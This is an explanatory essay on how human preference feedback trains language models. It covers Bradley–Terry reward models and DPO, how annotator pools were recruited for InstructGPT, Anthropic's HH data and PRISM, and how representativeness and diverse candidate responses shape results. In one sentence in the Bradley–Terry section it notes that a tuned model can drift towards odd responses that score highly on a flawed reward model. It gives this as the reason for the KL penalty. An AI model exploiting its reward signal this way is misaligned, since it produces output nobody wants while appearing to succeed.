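# Participatory and individualised human feedback in preference learning

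## How one annotator pool becomes one reward model

Language models become fluent by learning to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. This training alone does not make a model answer questions well or follow instructions, so developers then add a stage called preference learning, in which people compare responses and developers adjust the model towards the kind people chose. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response a person would pick, and then tune the language model to score well on it.

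The people who compare responses are usually paid contractors or crowdworkers, together called the annotator pool. Conventional preference learning treats the pool's judgements as noisy readings of one standard of quality. Participatory feedback gives members of the public some say over topics, wording or rules as well as ratings. Individualised feedback links each judgement to the person who made it, so that a model can learn what that person prefers.

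### From prompts to a tuned model

Later work treats the training sequence used for InstructGPT as standard. OpenAI built this family of models from GPT-3, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers first gathered prompts, most of them from customers using OpenAI's test interface and the rest written by contractors. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate examples of good answers to about 13,000 training prompts. Contractors wrote most of these answers.

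Next, the fine-tuned model generated several responses to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 preference comparisons and nine give 36. With about 33,000 training prompts, this produced several hundred thousand pairs with modest effort. To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the higher-ranked response in each pair the higher number.

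In the last step, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. In this step, the annotator pool's views on what makes a good response reached the language model only through these scores.

The method worked well enough to explain its spread. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

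### The Bradley–Terry formula

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method from a statistical angle, give the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt *x* and two responses *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

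Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score can be interpreted only relative to other scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If $y_w$ is the response a person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the loss to minimise over *n* comparisons is

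$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

A reward model's loss on a comparison is 0.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. The loss is calculated from the prompt and the two responses, without regard to who made the choice.

The reinforcement learning step then maximises the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

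$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model as a set of probabilities over responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. Reward models have flaws, so without the penalty the language model can drift towards odd responses that score highly but that nobody would like.

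Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets to the same place in one step. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two of them. What remains is a score that the language model itself supplies, written $s_\pi$ here. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of *r* removes the need for a reward model:

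$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - s_\pi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big), \qquad s_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the starting model, by more than that of the rejected one. This simplifies training considerably, but it doesn't address whose preferences count because, as Liu and colleagues point out, DPO inherits both the single score and the Bradley–Terry link.

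### Two pools from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Researchers screened candidates by measuring how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. The researchers also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who filled in a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%). More than 96% of the data was in English.

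The training labellers were selected partly for agreeing with the researchers, but they agreed with each other less often (72.6% of the time) than a second group that took no screening test and contributed no training data (77.3%). Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. This is decent evidence that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals. But the unscreened group came from the same vendors, so it is weak evidence about anyone outside that labour market.

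The labels reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. During training they told the contractors to prioritise helpfulness to the user, but for the final evaluations they told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness. Such a change in instructions alters which response counts as better, even if the contractors' own preferences stay the same.

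Anthropic gave its annotators much looser guidance. Its helpful-and-harmless (HH) data come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. In one task they chose the more helpful and honest response; in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. They had some written guidance, including a warning that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

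At an early stage, roughly 20 people in this pool produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by spot-checking how well people wrote, on the theory that good conversationalists would be good judges, and did not filter on agreement. When they checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People could also indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

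*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators in the HH data. The actual number of annotators may be somewhat higher, since 115 is also the number of general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, and another 28 people from a core group answered it. Of the 115 general workers surveyed, 94 were white and two were 65 or older.

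Zhang and colleagues also record that HH had one annotator per prompt and that its labels are not separated by annotator. Most InstructGPT comparisons likewise had a single labeller, to limit cost. With only one judgement per pair, nobody can tell from the data whether people would split evenly on a question or all agree.

### Prescribed labels and personal judgement

Whether 63% agreement is a problem depends on what the annotators had to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, written guidelines define the right label and the annotator's job is to apply them. Disagreement then means that somebody made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. In descriptive annotation, the instructions ask for the annotator's own view, and disagreement may be exactly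 what the researcher wants to measure. (It may also be carelessness, and the label alone won't tell you which.)

Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. They assigned 60 annotators at random to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition, but no guidelines.

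| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.20 with an agreement rate of 73.9% implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. I think the control group's result matters more to anyone who designs annotation tasks, because asking people to apply a standard had no effect until the standard was explained at length.

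InstructGPT leaned towards the prescriptive approach, giving annotators long instructions and a chat room for hard cases. HH's data collection was closer to descriptive, but its training treated the choices as if they all expressed one standard. Röttger and colleagues warn about this kind of middle ground, where a dataset neither records a range of beliefs in usable form nor encodes one belief consistently. Bai and colleagues, however, set out to test a training technique and said they were not trying to define helpfulness. They hoped varied data would make up for the lack of filtering, and for everyday requests it may well have.

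### A pool with two groups in it

A hypothetical example shows the effect of merging feedback from people whose preferences really differ. Suppose a pool has two groups. Members of the first, who make up 60% of the pool, each prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, while members of the second each prefer A with probability 0.2. Everyone contributes the same number of comparisons, and nobody records who belongs to which group.

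| | Probability of preferring A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Second group (40%) | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The pooled probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. The loss is lowest when the model's prediction matches that frequency, which requires a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. This gap makes the first group look nearly indifferent when its members have a strong preference, and it reverses the second group's preference.

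A pool in which every person preferred A with probability 0.62 would generate the same data as one whose members differ but average 0.62. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.62 more precise but would not show which pool produced it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the assumption, in normal use of the Bradley–Terry model, that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

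The usual calibration checks don't catch this either. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models for helpfulness were very well calibrated, in that the predicted probabilities matched how often crowdworkers chose each response. The pooled model in the example is also perfectly calibrated, since it predicts that 62% of choices will go to A, and 62% do. But it is less accurate than it could be. Always predicting A is right 62% of the time, whereas predicting A for the first group and B for the second is right 86% of the time.

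Tuning the language model can then turn a slight average preference into a near-uniform answer. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, and we count only those two answers, then by the exact solution above the tuned model gives A 62% of the time with a penalty weight β of 1. With β at 0.1, it gives A more than 99% of the time, so people in the second group, who would choose B four times out of five, would hardly ever see it.

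One common refinement gives each annotator a reliability number that multiplies the score gap between two answers, so that a careless annotator's choices look more random than a careful one's. This is a reasonable way to model carelessness, but as long as the number is positive, every annotator in the model still leans towards the same answer. The model therefore rates annotators who want something else as unreliable.

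None of this matters on prompts where the groups agree, and pooling helps there by averaging out mistakes. Where they disagree, developers can depart from the conventional process in three ways. They can change whom they ask. In the example, B would win if the first group made up less than about 43% of the pool, so a pool that misrepresents the population can get even the majority's preference backwards. They can ask the public for rules, which keeps a single standard but lets people outside the company argue over what it contains. Or they can keep preferences separate, learning 2.20 and −1.39 as values for two different groups, or even learning each individual's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues suggested a version of this last approach in 2022, with models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. They added that someone would still have to decide which groups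 to represent, and that a model built for one group may affect everyone else.

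## Recruiting a broader or more representative pool

Developers who want a different mix of people in the annotator pool can open the task to anyone, recruit for variety, or match the pool's make-up to that of a particular population. The label "diverse" is easily applied to all three, which obscures the differences between them. A pool open to anyone can still consist mostly of young male programmers, and one that includes people from dozens of countries can still be unrepresentative of each country's population.

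### Open doors, variety and proportion

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION launched OpenAssistant, a project that gathered training conversations from volunteers. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), more than 13,000 people contributed in 35 languages, although half of the material was in English. The organisers posted a survey of contributors on the project's Discord channel. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports 270 replies, overwhelmingly from men, though the respondents varied in education and experience of AI. They were only about 2% of the volunteers, and a Discord announcement mostly reaches people who are already active there, so the make-up of the rest is largely unknown.

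Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a free public website for ranking models, has a much larger pool of volunteers. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or for a tie (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, with 77% of conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million votes a year later.

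These voters are self-selected, and *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that 30% of the site's prompts were about software development or AI. Nobody can correct for this, because the votes are anonymous. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a public release of about 136,000 votes from 2025, in which the prompt's language is the only clue to a voter's group. The French government runs a similar site, and *compar:IA* (2026) describes the same tilt towards people already interested in AI, adding that outreach through schools and institutions reinforced it. More votes would only give a more precise estimate of what the site's visitors prefer.

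Recruiting for variety helps researchers find out where people disagree. If they recruit 100 people from each of ten countries, for example, they can compare the countries. But the average over all 1,000 people doesn't represent the countries' combined population, because it gives a small country like Estonia as much weight as India.

For a representative sample, researchers choose participants so that the group matches a defined population on traits such as age, gender and region. Survey statisticians would ideally select people at random from the whole population, so that the sample also roughly matches it on traits nobody measured. Researchers who build preference datasets rarely come close to this, and usually match only a few traits among people who have already signed up for paid online studies.

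### From a population to a set of weights

Recruitment starts with choosing a population, such as a country's adults, a product's users or everyone the product affects. The right mix of participants depends on this choice, which isn't a statistical one.

Researchers can recruit only from their sampling frame, the list of people they could select. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a company that connects researchers with paid participants. They wanted fluent English speakers living in the country where they were born, and Prolific had 100,585 of them. About 70% lived in the US or the UK. All 6,584 in Africa lived in South Africa, so a quota for Africa would in practice have been a quota for South Africa.

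Quotas fix how many places go to each group. A quota on a trait changes the result only if the trait is related to what people prefer. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a dataset built on international surveys of values, therefore chose its traits partly by how much of the variation in people's values they explained. Its simulations suggested that 50 to 100 people per country were enough to get the mix of traits close to the target in all 92 countries. However, a sample that matches the target mix can still give imprecise estimates of what people in a country think. Even a random sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a question that splits a country evenly.

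Separate quotas for each trait can also hide unrepresentative combinations of traits. A sample can meet quotas of half women and half over 50 even if every woman in it is over 50 and every man is younger. Setting a quota for each combination prevents this, but the quotas soon become tiny. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a sample of 300, the quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 may be 0.83 people.

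Researchers can reduce any remaining mismatch between the sample and the population by weighting participants. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if a group is 20% of the population but only 80 of 1,000 participants (8%), each of its members gets a weight of 2.5.

| | Share of population | Participants | Weight | Weighted total |
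|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 20% | 80 | 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 80% | 920 | 0.80 / 0.92 ≈ 0.87 | 800 |

The weighted totals now match the population. The price is some precision, because the result leans harder on fewer people. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{80 \times 2.5^2 + 920 \times 0.87^2} \approx 836$$

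The weighted average is about as precise as one from 836 people recruited in the right proportions. Whether this loss of precision is worthwhile depends on how much the groups differ. If 30% of the group and 70% of everyone else prefer response A, the unweighted figure is 66.8% and the correct one is 62%. Weighting removes this error of nearly 5 points and raises the standard error only from about 1.5 points to 1.7. If the groups agree, weighting reduces precision without correcting any bias.

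Weighting adds no information about the group itself. The estimate of its views still rests on 80 people, so the margin of error is about 11 points, and a careless member now counts almost three times as much as a careless person elsewhere. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no members in the sample.

If the budget allows, it is better to recruit more people from small groups than their share of the population requires and then weight their responses down. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) did this in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* with 23,404 participants in the UK and US. All three work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. They collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of 22 groups, defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation, and used census weights to combine the group results into one ranking. This gave them usable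 estimates for small groups as well as for the population.

Carrying weights over into training takes one more correction, because people contribute different amounts of data. Roughly 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early comparisons, and a pool with perfect demographics would still mostly reflect its busiest members if every comparison counted equally. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, average each person's loss before applying the weight:

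$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the ordinary loss on person *i*'s *j*-th comparison, $N_i$ is the number of comparisons they made, and $w_i$ is their weight. Two people with the same weight now have the same influence, even if one made 500 comparisons and the other made five.

### How PRISM gathered its feedback

PRISM combines participants from many countries with representative samples from the UK and the US. Kirk and colleagues collected the dataset in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and living in 38. They ran 33 recruitment studies, including two for the UK and US samples and one for several Asian countries together. Outside the UK and US, they capped each country at 100 places and balanced the sexes where there were enough people.

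The UK and US samples were meant to have 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Attacks on the website interrupted some participants, who came back to finish after Prolific had given their places to others, so the samples grew to 341 in the UK and 386 in the US. When Kirk and colleagues compared them with the census, the US sample in particular had too many white and middle-aged people. They then selected better-matched subsets of 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. The shares of some groups still differed from the census by as much as 7 percentage points. For instance, the UK subset had too few people over 65, and the US subset still had too many white participants. Asian women aged 45 to 54 could not be included because there were none among the eligible participants.

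Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, their experience with language models and what they wanted from one. They also described their values in their own words and wrote a short set of instructions for an ideal model. Nearly everyone thought it important for a model to be factual, fluent and helpful. Answers on whether it should be aligned with values varied widely, with a mean of 54 out of 100.

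In the second stage, 1,396 of the participants talked to the models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded this as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn for the participant to rate.

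Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good, so this was descriptive annotation, which invites people's own views. The study collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. A participant code links every score to the survey, which makes the feedback individualised. Other researchers can also use the codes to reweight the sample or pick out subgroups, which they can't do with anonymous arena votes.

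### Who raises which topics

Participants chose their own topics, so recruitment could affect the prompts as well as the ratings. To check this, Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts by similarity of meaning. About 70% fell into 22 topics, and the rest fitted none. The researchers estimated how participants' gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion related to the chance of raising each topic, controlling for conversation type.

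The instructions had a large effect on what people discussed. When the researchers asked for controversy, people were more likely to bring up abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict, and when the subject was left open, they more often asked about recipes, travel and popular culture. Identity had a smaller effect. Of the estimated relationships between identity and topic, 11% were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people raised elections and travel more than younger people did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

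But people from different demographic groups mostly started similar conversations. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% had contributors at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people contributed to a cluster about whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people still rated answers differently when the prompts were effectively the same. Without this check, a difference in ratings between groups might only mean that they had asked about different things.

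### Rankings that move with the sample

For the second study, Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, with equal numbers of each conversation type. They treated scores less than about 5 points apart as ties. The ranking is based on an imagined walk from model to model, in which each step favours models that beat the current one. A model's ranking score is the share of time the walk spends on it.

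In random samples of 100 people, the differences among the top ten models were mostly indistinguishable from noise. Rankings also varied by conversation topic and participants' location. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open-ended ones, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants, Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa, and a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia.

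The regional results are the most striking and probably the least reliable. Only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa. If 100 people are too few to separate the leading models, chance could explain much of a seven-place jump in one of these groups.

The larger study by Petrova and colleagues gives firmer evidence. They ranked 28 models and found that a model's position in an age group differed from its overall position by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium, another Mistral model, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of the average shift is noise, but a change in the top-ranked model is harder to attribute to noise. A pool of young contractors,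 like the one behind InstructGPT, could well pick a different winner from one that matched the population by age.

PRISM's ranking also differed from Chatbot Arena's. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and Zephyr 7B did significantly better. Better recruitment may explain the difference, but PRISM was also full of moral and political questions, while arena users often ask about code, and PRISM participants were paid. Kirk and colleagues list all of these as possible causes, and the comparison can't separate them.

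### Letting a sample choose for everyone

The third study examines what happens when some people pick the model that everybody has to use. Kirk and colleagues drew a random sample from the UK or US participants and selected the model with the highest average rating in that sample. They measured how well this model served a wider population, either by its average rating there or by how often people rated it highest among the models shown in the opening turn. They repeated the draw many times to see how often a given way of sampling led to a bad choice.

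They compared seven ways of sampling. Four drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample. The other three each drew 100 people who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over.

Small samples were more likely to choose a worse model. In the US results, 100 representative people also beat 100 men in a strong sense. Whatever level of average satisfaction one sets as a target, the representative sample was at least as likely to reach it. (Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.)

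In Kirk and colleagues' study, samples of 100 white people did at least as well as representative samples on average satisfaction across the whole US population. White people make up most of that population, so a model they like tends to score well on average. Non-white participants were worse off, but a developer who checked only the average would miss this and see no reason to recruit anyone else.

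Even the best single choice left many people preferring something else. For the US, the model that people most often rated highest had a 45% chance of coming top among the models on screen, usually four, compared with 25% if all models were equally good. Its chance of being someone's favourite among all 21 can only be lower. Not all of the times it was beaten reflect a clash of values, since each rating concerned one answer to one prompt and people's scores are noisy. But even a perfectly representative pool wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it would still have to choose one model for everyone.

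### Training on a representative panel

Kirk and colleagues chose among finished models, whereas Sana and colleagues used PRISM's data to test whether training on the preferences of a more representative pool improves a model. They selected people by sortition, the lottery that citizens' assemblies use to choose members while meeting demographic quotas. Their quotas matched the US adult population on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. From the 1,394 people whose preferences they could use, the largest panel that could meet every quota to within 10% had 145 members.

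They used DPO to train three versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first was trained on all 57,750 preference pairs, the second on the 5,737 pairs from a single panel, and the third on all the pairs, with each person weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that a separate group of about 1,000 US adults had helped to write.

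The panel-trained model beat the model trained on everybody in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version beat it in only 52.0%. Sana and colleagues take this as support for representative panels. But they also prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw, so both versions target the same population. If representativeness explained most of the gain, both should have improved by similar amounts.

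Most of the panel's advantage may come from repetition in training rather than representativeness. Every version received the same number of training updates, so the panel's pairs were repeated about 20 times and the full set only twice. When Sana and colleagues retrained the panel version with fewer updates, the models ranked in the same order, which makes this explanation less likely. The 145 people on the panel may also have suited the test unusually well, and there is no way to tell with only one panel. The small gain from weighting (52.0%, with a confidence interval from 50.6% to 53.4%) is probably the better guide to what representativeness contributed.

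### What the quotas leave out

Only 56 of the 145 people on the panel for US adults came from PRISM's US studies. Most of the others were in the UK or other countries. They fit the quotas for age, religion and marital status, and no quota required them to be American. Sana and colleagues accepted this because a purely American pool would have been smaller, and they acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

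PRISM's coverage is narrower than its participants' 75 countries of birth suggest. About 99% of its text is in English. About 65% of participants were white and 59% had a degree. None lived in India, China, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil. The Asian recruitment study had 18 people, which matches the number of PRISM participants living in Japan and South Korea. The models date from 2023, so the rankings are of little use for choosing one today. Developers had already tuned many of these models, which limited the variety of answers participants could choose from. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" because people could choose the subject and say what they thought but had no power over what any company did with its model.

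Crowdworkers can also differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and gender, and matching a sample to the census can't fix that. Suppose half of all adults are wary of chatbots but only a fifth of crowdworkers are, and that this holds for every combination of age, ethnicity and gender. Researchers could fill every quota exactly, so that every weight was 1, and still have a sample in which only 20% of people were wary. To correct this, they would have to ask participants about wariness and know how common it is in the population, which a census doesn't record.

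## Choosing the prompts and responses people compare

Participants can choose only among the responses they are shown, which researchers call the candidate set. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If a model generates only secular replies, a religious participant has to pick the one they like best, which makes it look as if they wanted secular comfort. The reward model's training data then include no comparisons with a religious reply to that prompt, so any score it later gives one is extrapolated from other prompts. Recruiting more religious people wouldn't help, because they would be choosing from the same secular replies.

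Developers usually draw the candidates independently. They give a model the same prompt several times, and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. If each reply has probability *p* of being religious, the chance that a set of *n* replies contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 4% and four replies, this comes to 15%. We can't learn from the other 85% of sets whether the participant would have preferred a religious reply.

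### Sixty everyday prompts in five countries

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed people and tested models. They used two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

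The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four short replies to each. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all four replies. One was its default answer. The researchers selected and labelled the other three by hand, two leaning towards opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. About 70% of the prompts varied on one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The rest varied on gender roles or on individualism against collectivism.

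Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply counted as 1, the balanced reply as 0.5, and the traditional or survival reply as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The five countries had similar scores, which clustered around the middle with a substantial share of people towards each end. On everyday prompts, recruiting from more countries may therefore add less variety than one would expect from the World Values Survey, where countries differ on these dimensions.

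The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, 20 times each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare every answer with the balanced reply. Its judgments had matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time, depending on language and dimension. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

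That figure needs care because it excludes every choice of the default Llama reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, so if these were equally common, a typical American's score on each rests on about three choices. A person who picked at random among the labelled replies would also score away from the midpoint about three times in four. If the cut-off were the midpoint on both dimensions, roughly 40% of such people would count as matching the models. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they vary much less by chance. The evidence that models lean the same way is therefore stronger than the estimate of how many people they leave out.

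The replies differed in more than values. When a user asked how to change a flat tyre, the survival reply introduced a step-by-step guide but included no steps, and the self-expression reply described the job as potentially meditative. Only the default reply covered the wheel nuts and the jack. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged replies on grounds other than values, and this probably explains part of the default's popularity.

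The models' lean also varied by language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When prompted to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model generated text that emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

### Similar answers from different models

Using several models adds less variety if they all give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot use. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with a similarity near 1 for answers that mean nearly the same thing. For 79% of prompts, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models,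 the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a social media page.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score high even when their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has established how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

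The two groups also disagree about the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, with time as a river and as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of answers, the weaver in 13.6%, and many rarer images. This is more variety than two clusters, but still a problem for building candidate sets. If four answers were drawn at random from this pool, all four would include a river about 42% of the time. People may well prefer the river just as often, but a participant who would prefer a different metaphor can choose it only if it is among the answers shown.

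### Asking for four answers at once

Raising the temperature doesn't reliably solve this. Zhang and colleagues found no steady relationship between temperature and the range of values in the replies, since more random wording can express the same outlook. They instead propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one type of response in a set makes another of the same type less likely. They implemented it by prompting one model, in two sentences, to write four responses reflecting a variety of values and to mark where each begins. Unlike in independent sampling, the model can take account of the replies it has already written.

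When a user said they were procrastinating and asked to chat, four independent replies from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four replies together, one suggested the user might need a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third proposed starting with just five minutes of work.

The researchers measured coverage as the share of four-reply sets in which at least one reply expressed a given value. Averaged across models, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. If 15% is the coverage from four independent draws, the formula above implies that reaching 60% would take at least 23 draws per set.

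Negative correlation alone probably can't account for such a jump. If 4% of replies are traditional, then even with never more than one to a set, only 16% of sets would contain one. The new prompt must therefore also make traditional replies more common overall. This is useful for collecting preferences, but the sets no longer show how the model normally behaves. The model's traditional replies may also be caricatures that few traditional people would choose. One of Llama's replies to the procrastinating user began by saying that it came from someone who values productivity. In a smaller preliminary study, with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe the reply they wanted if none of the options suited them. That can reveal replies the model fails to produce, but it takes participants much more effort than picking from a list.

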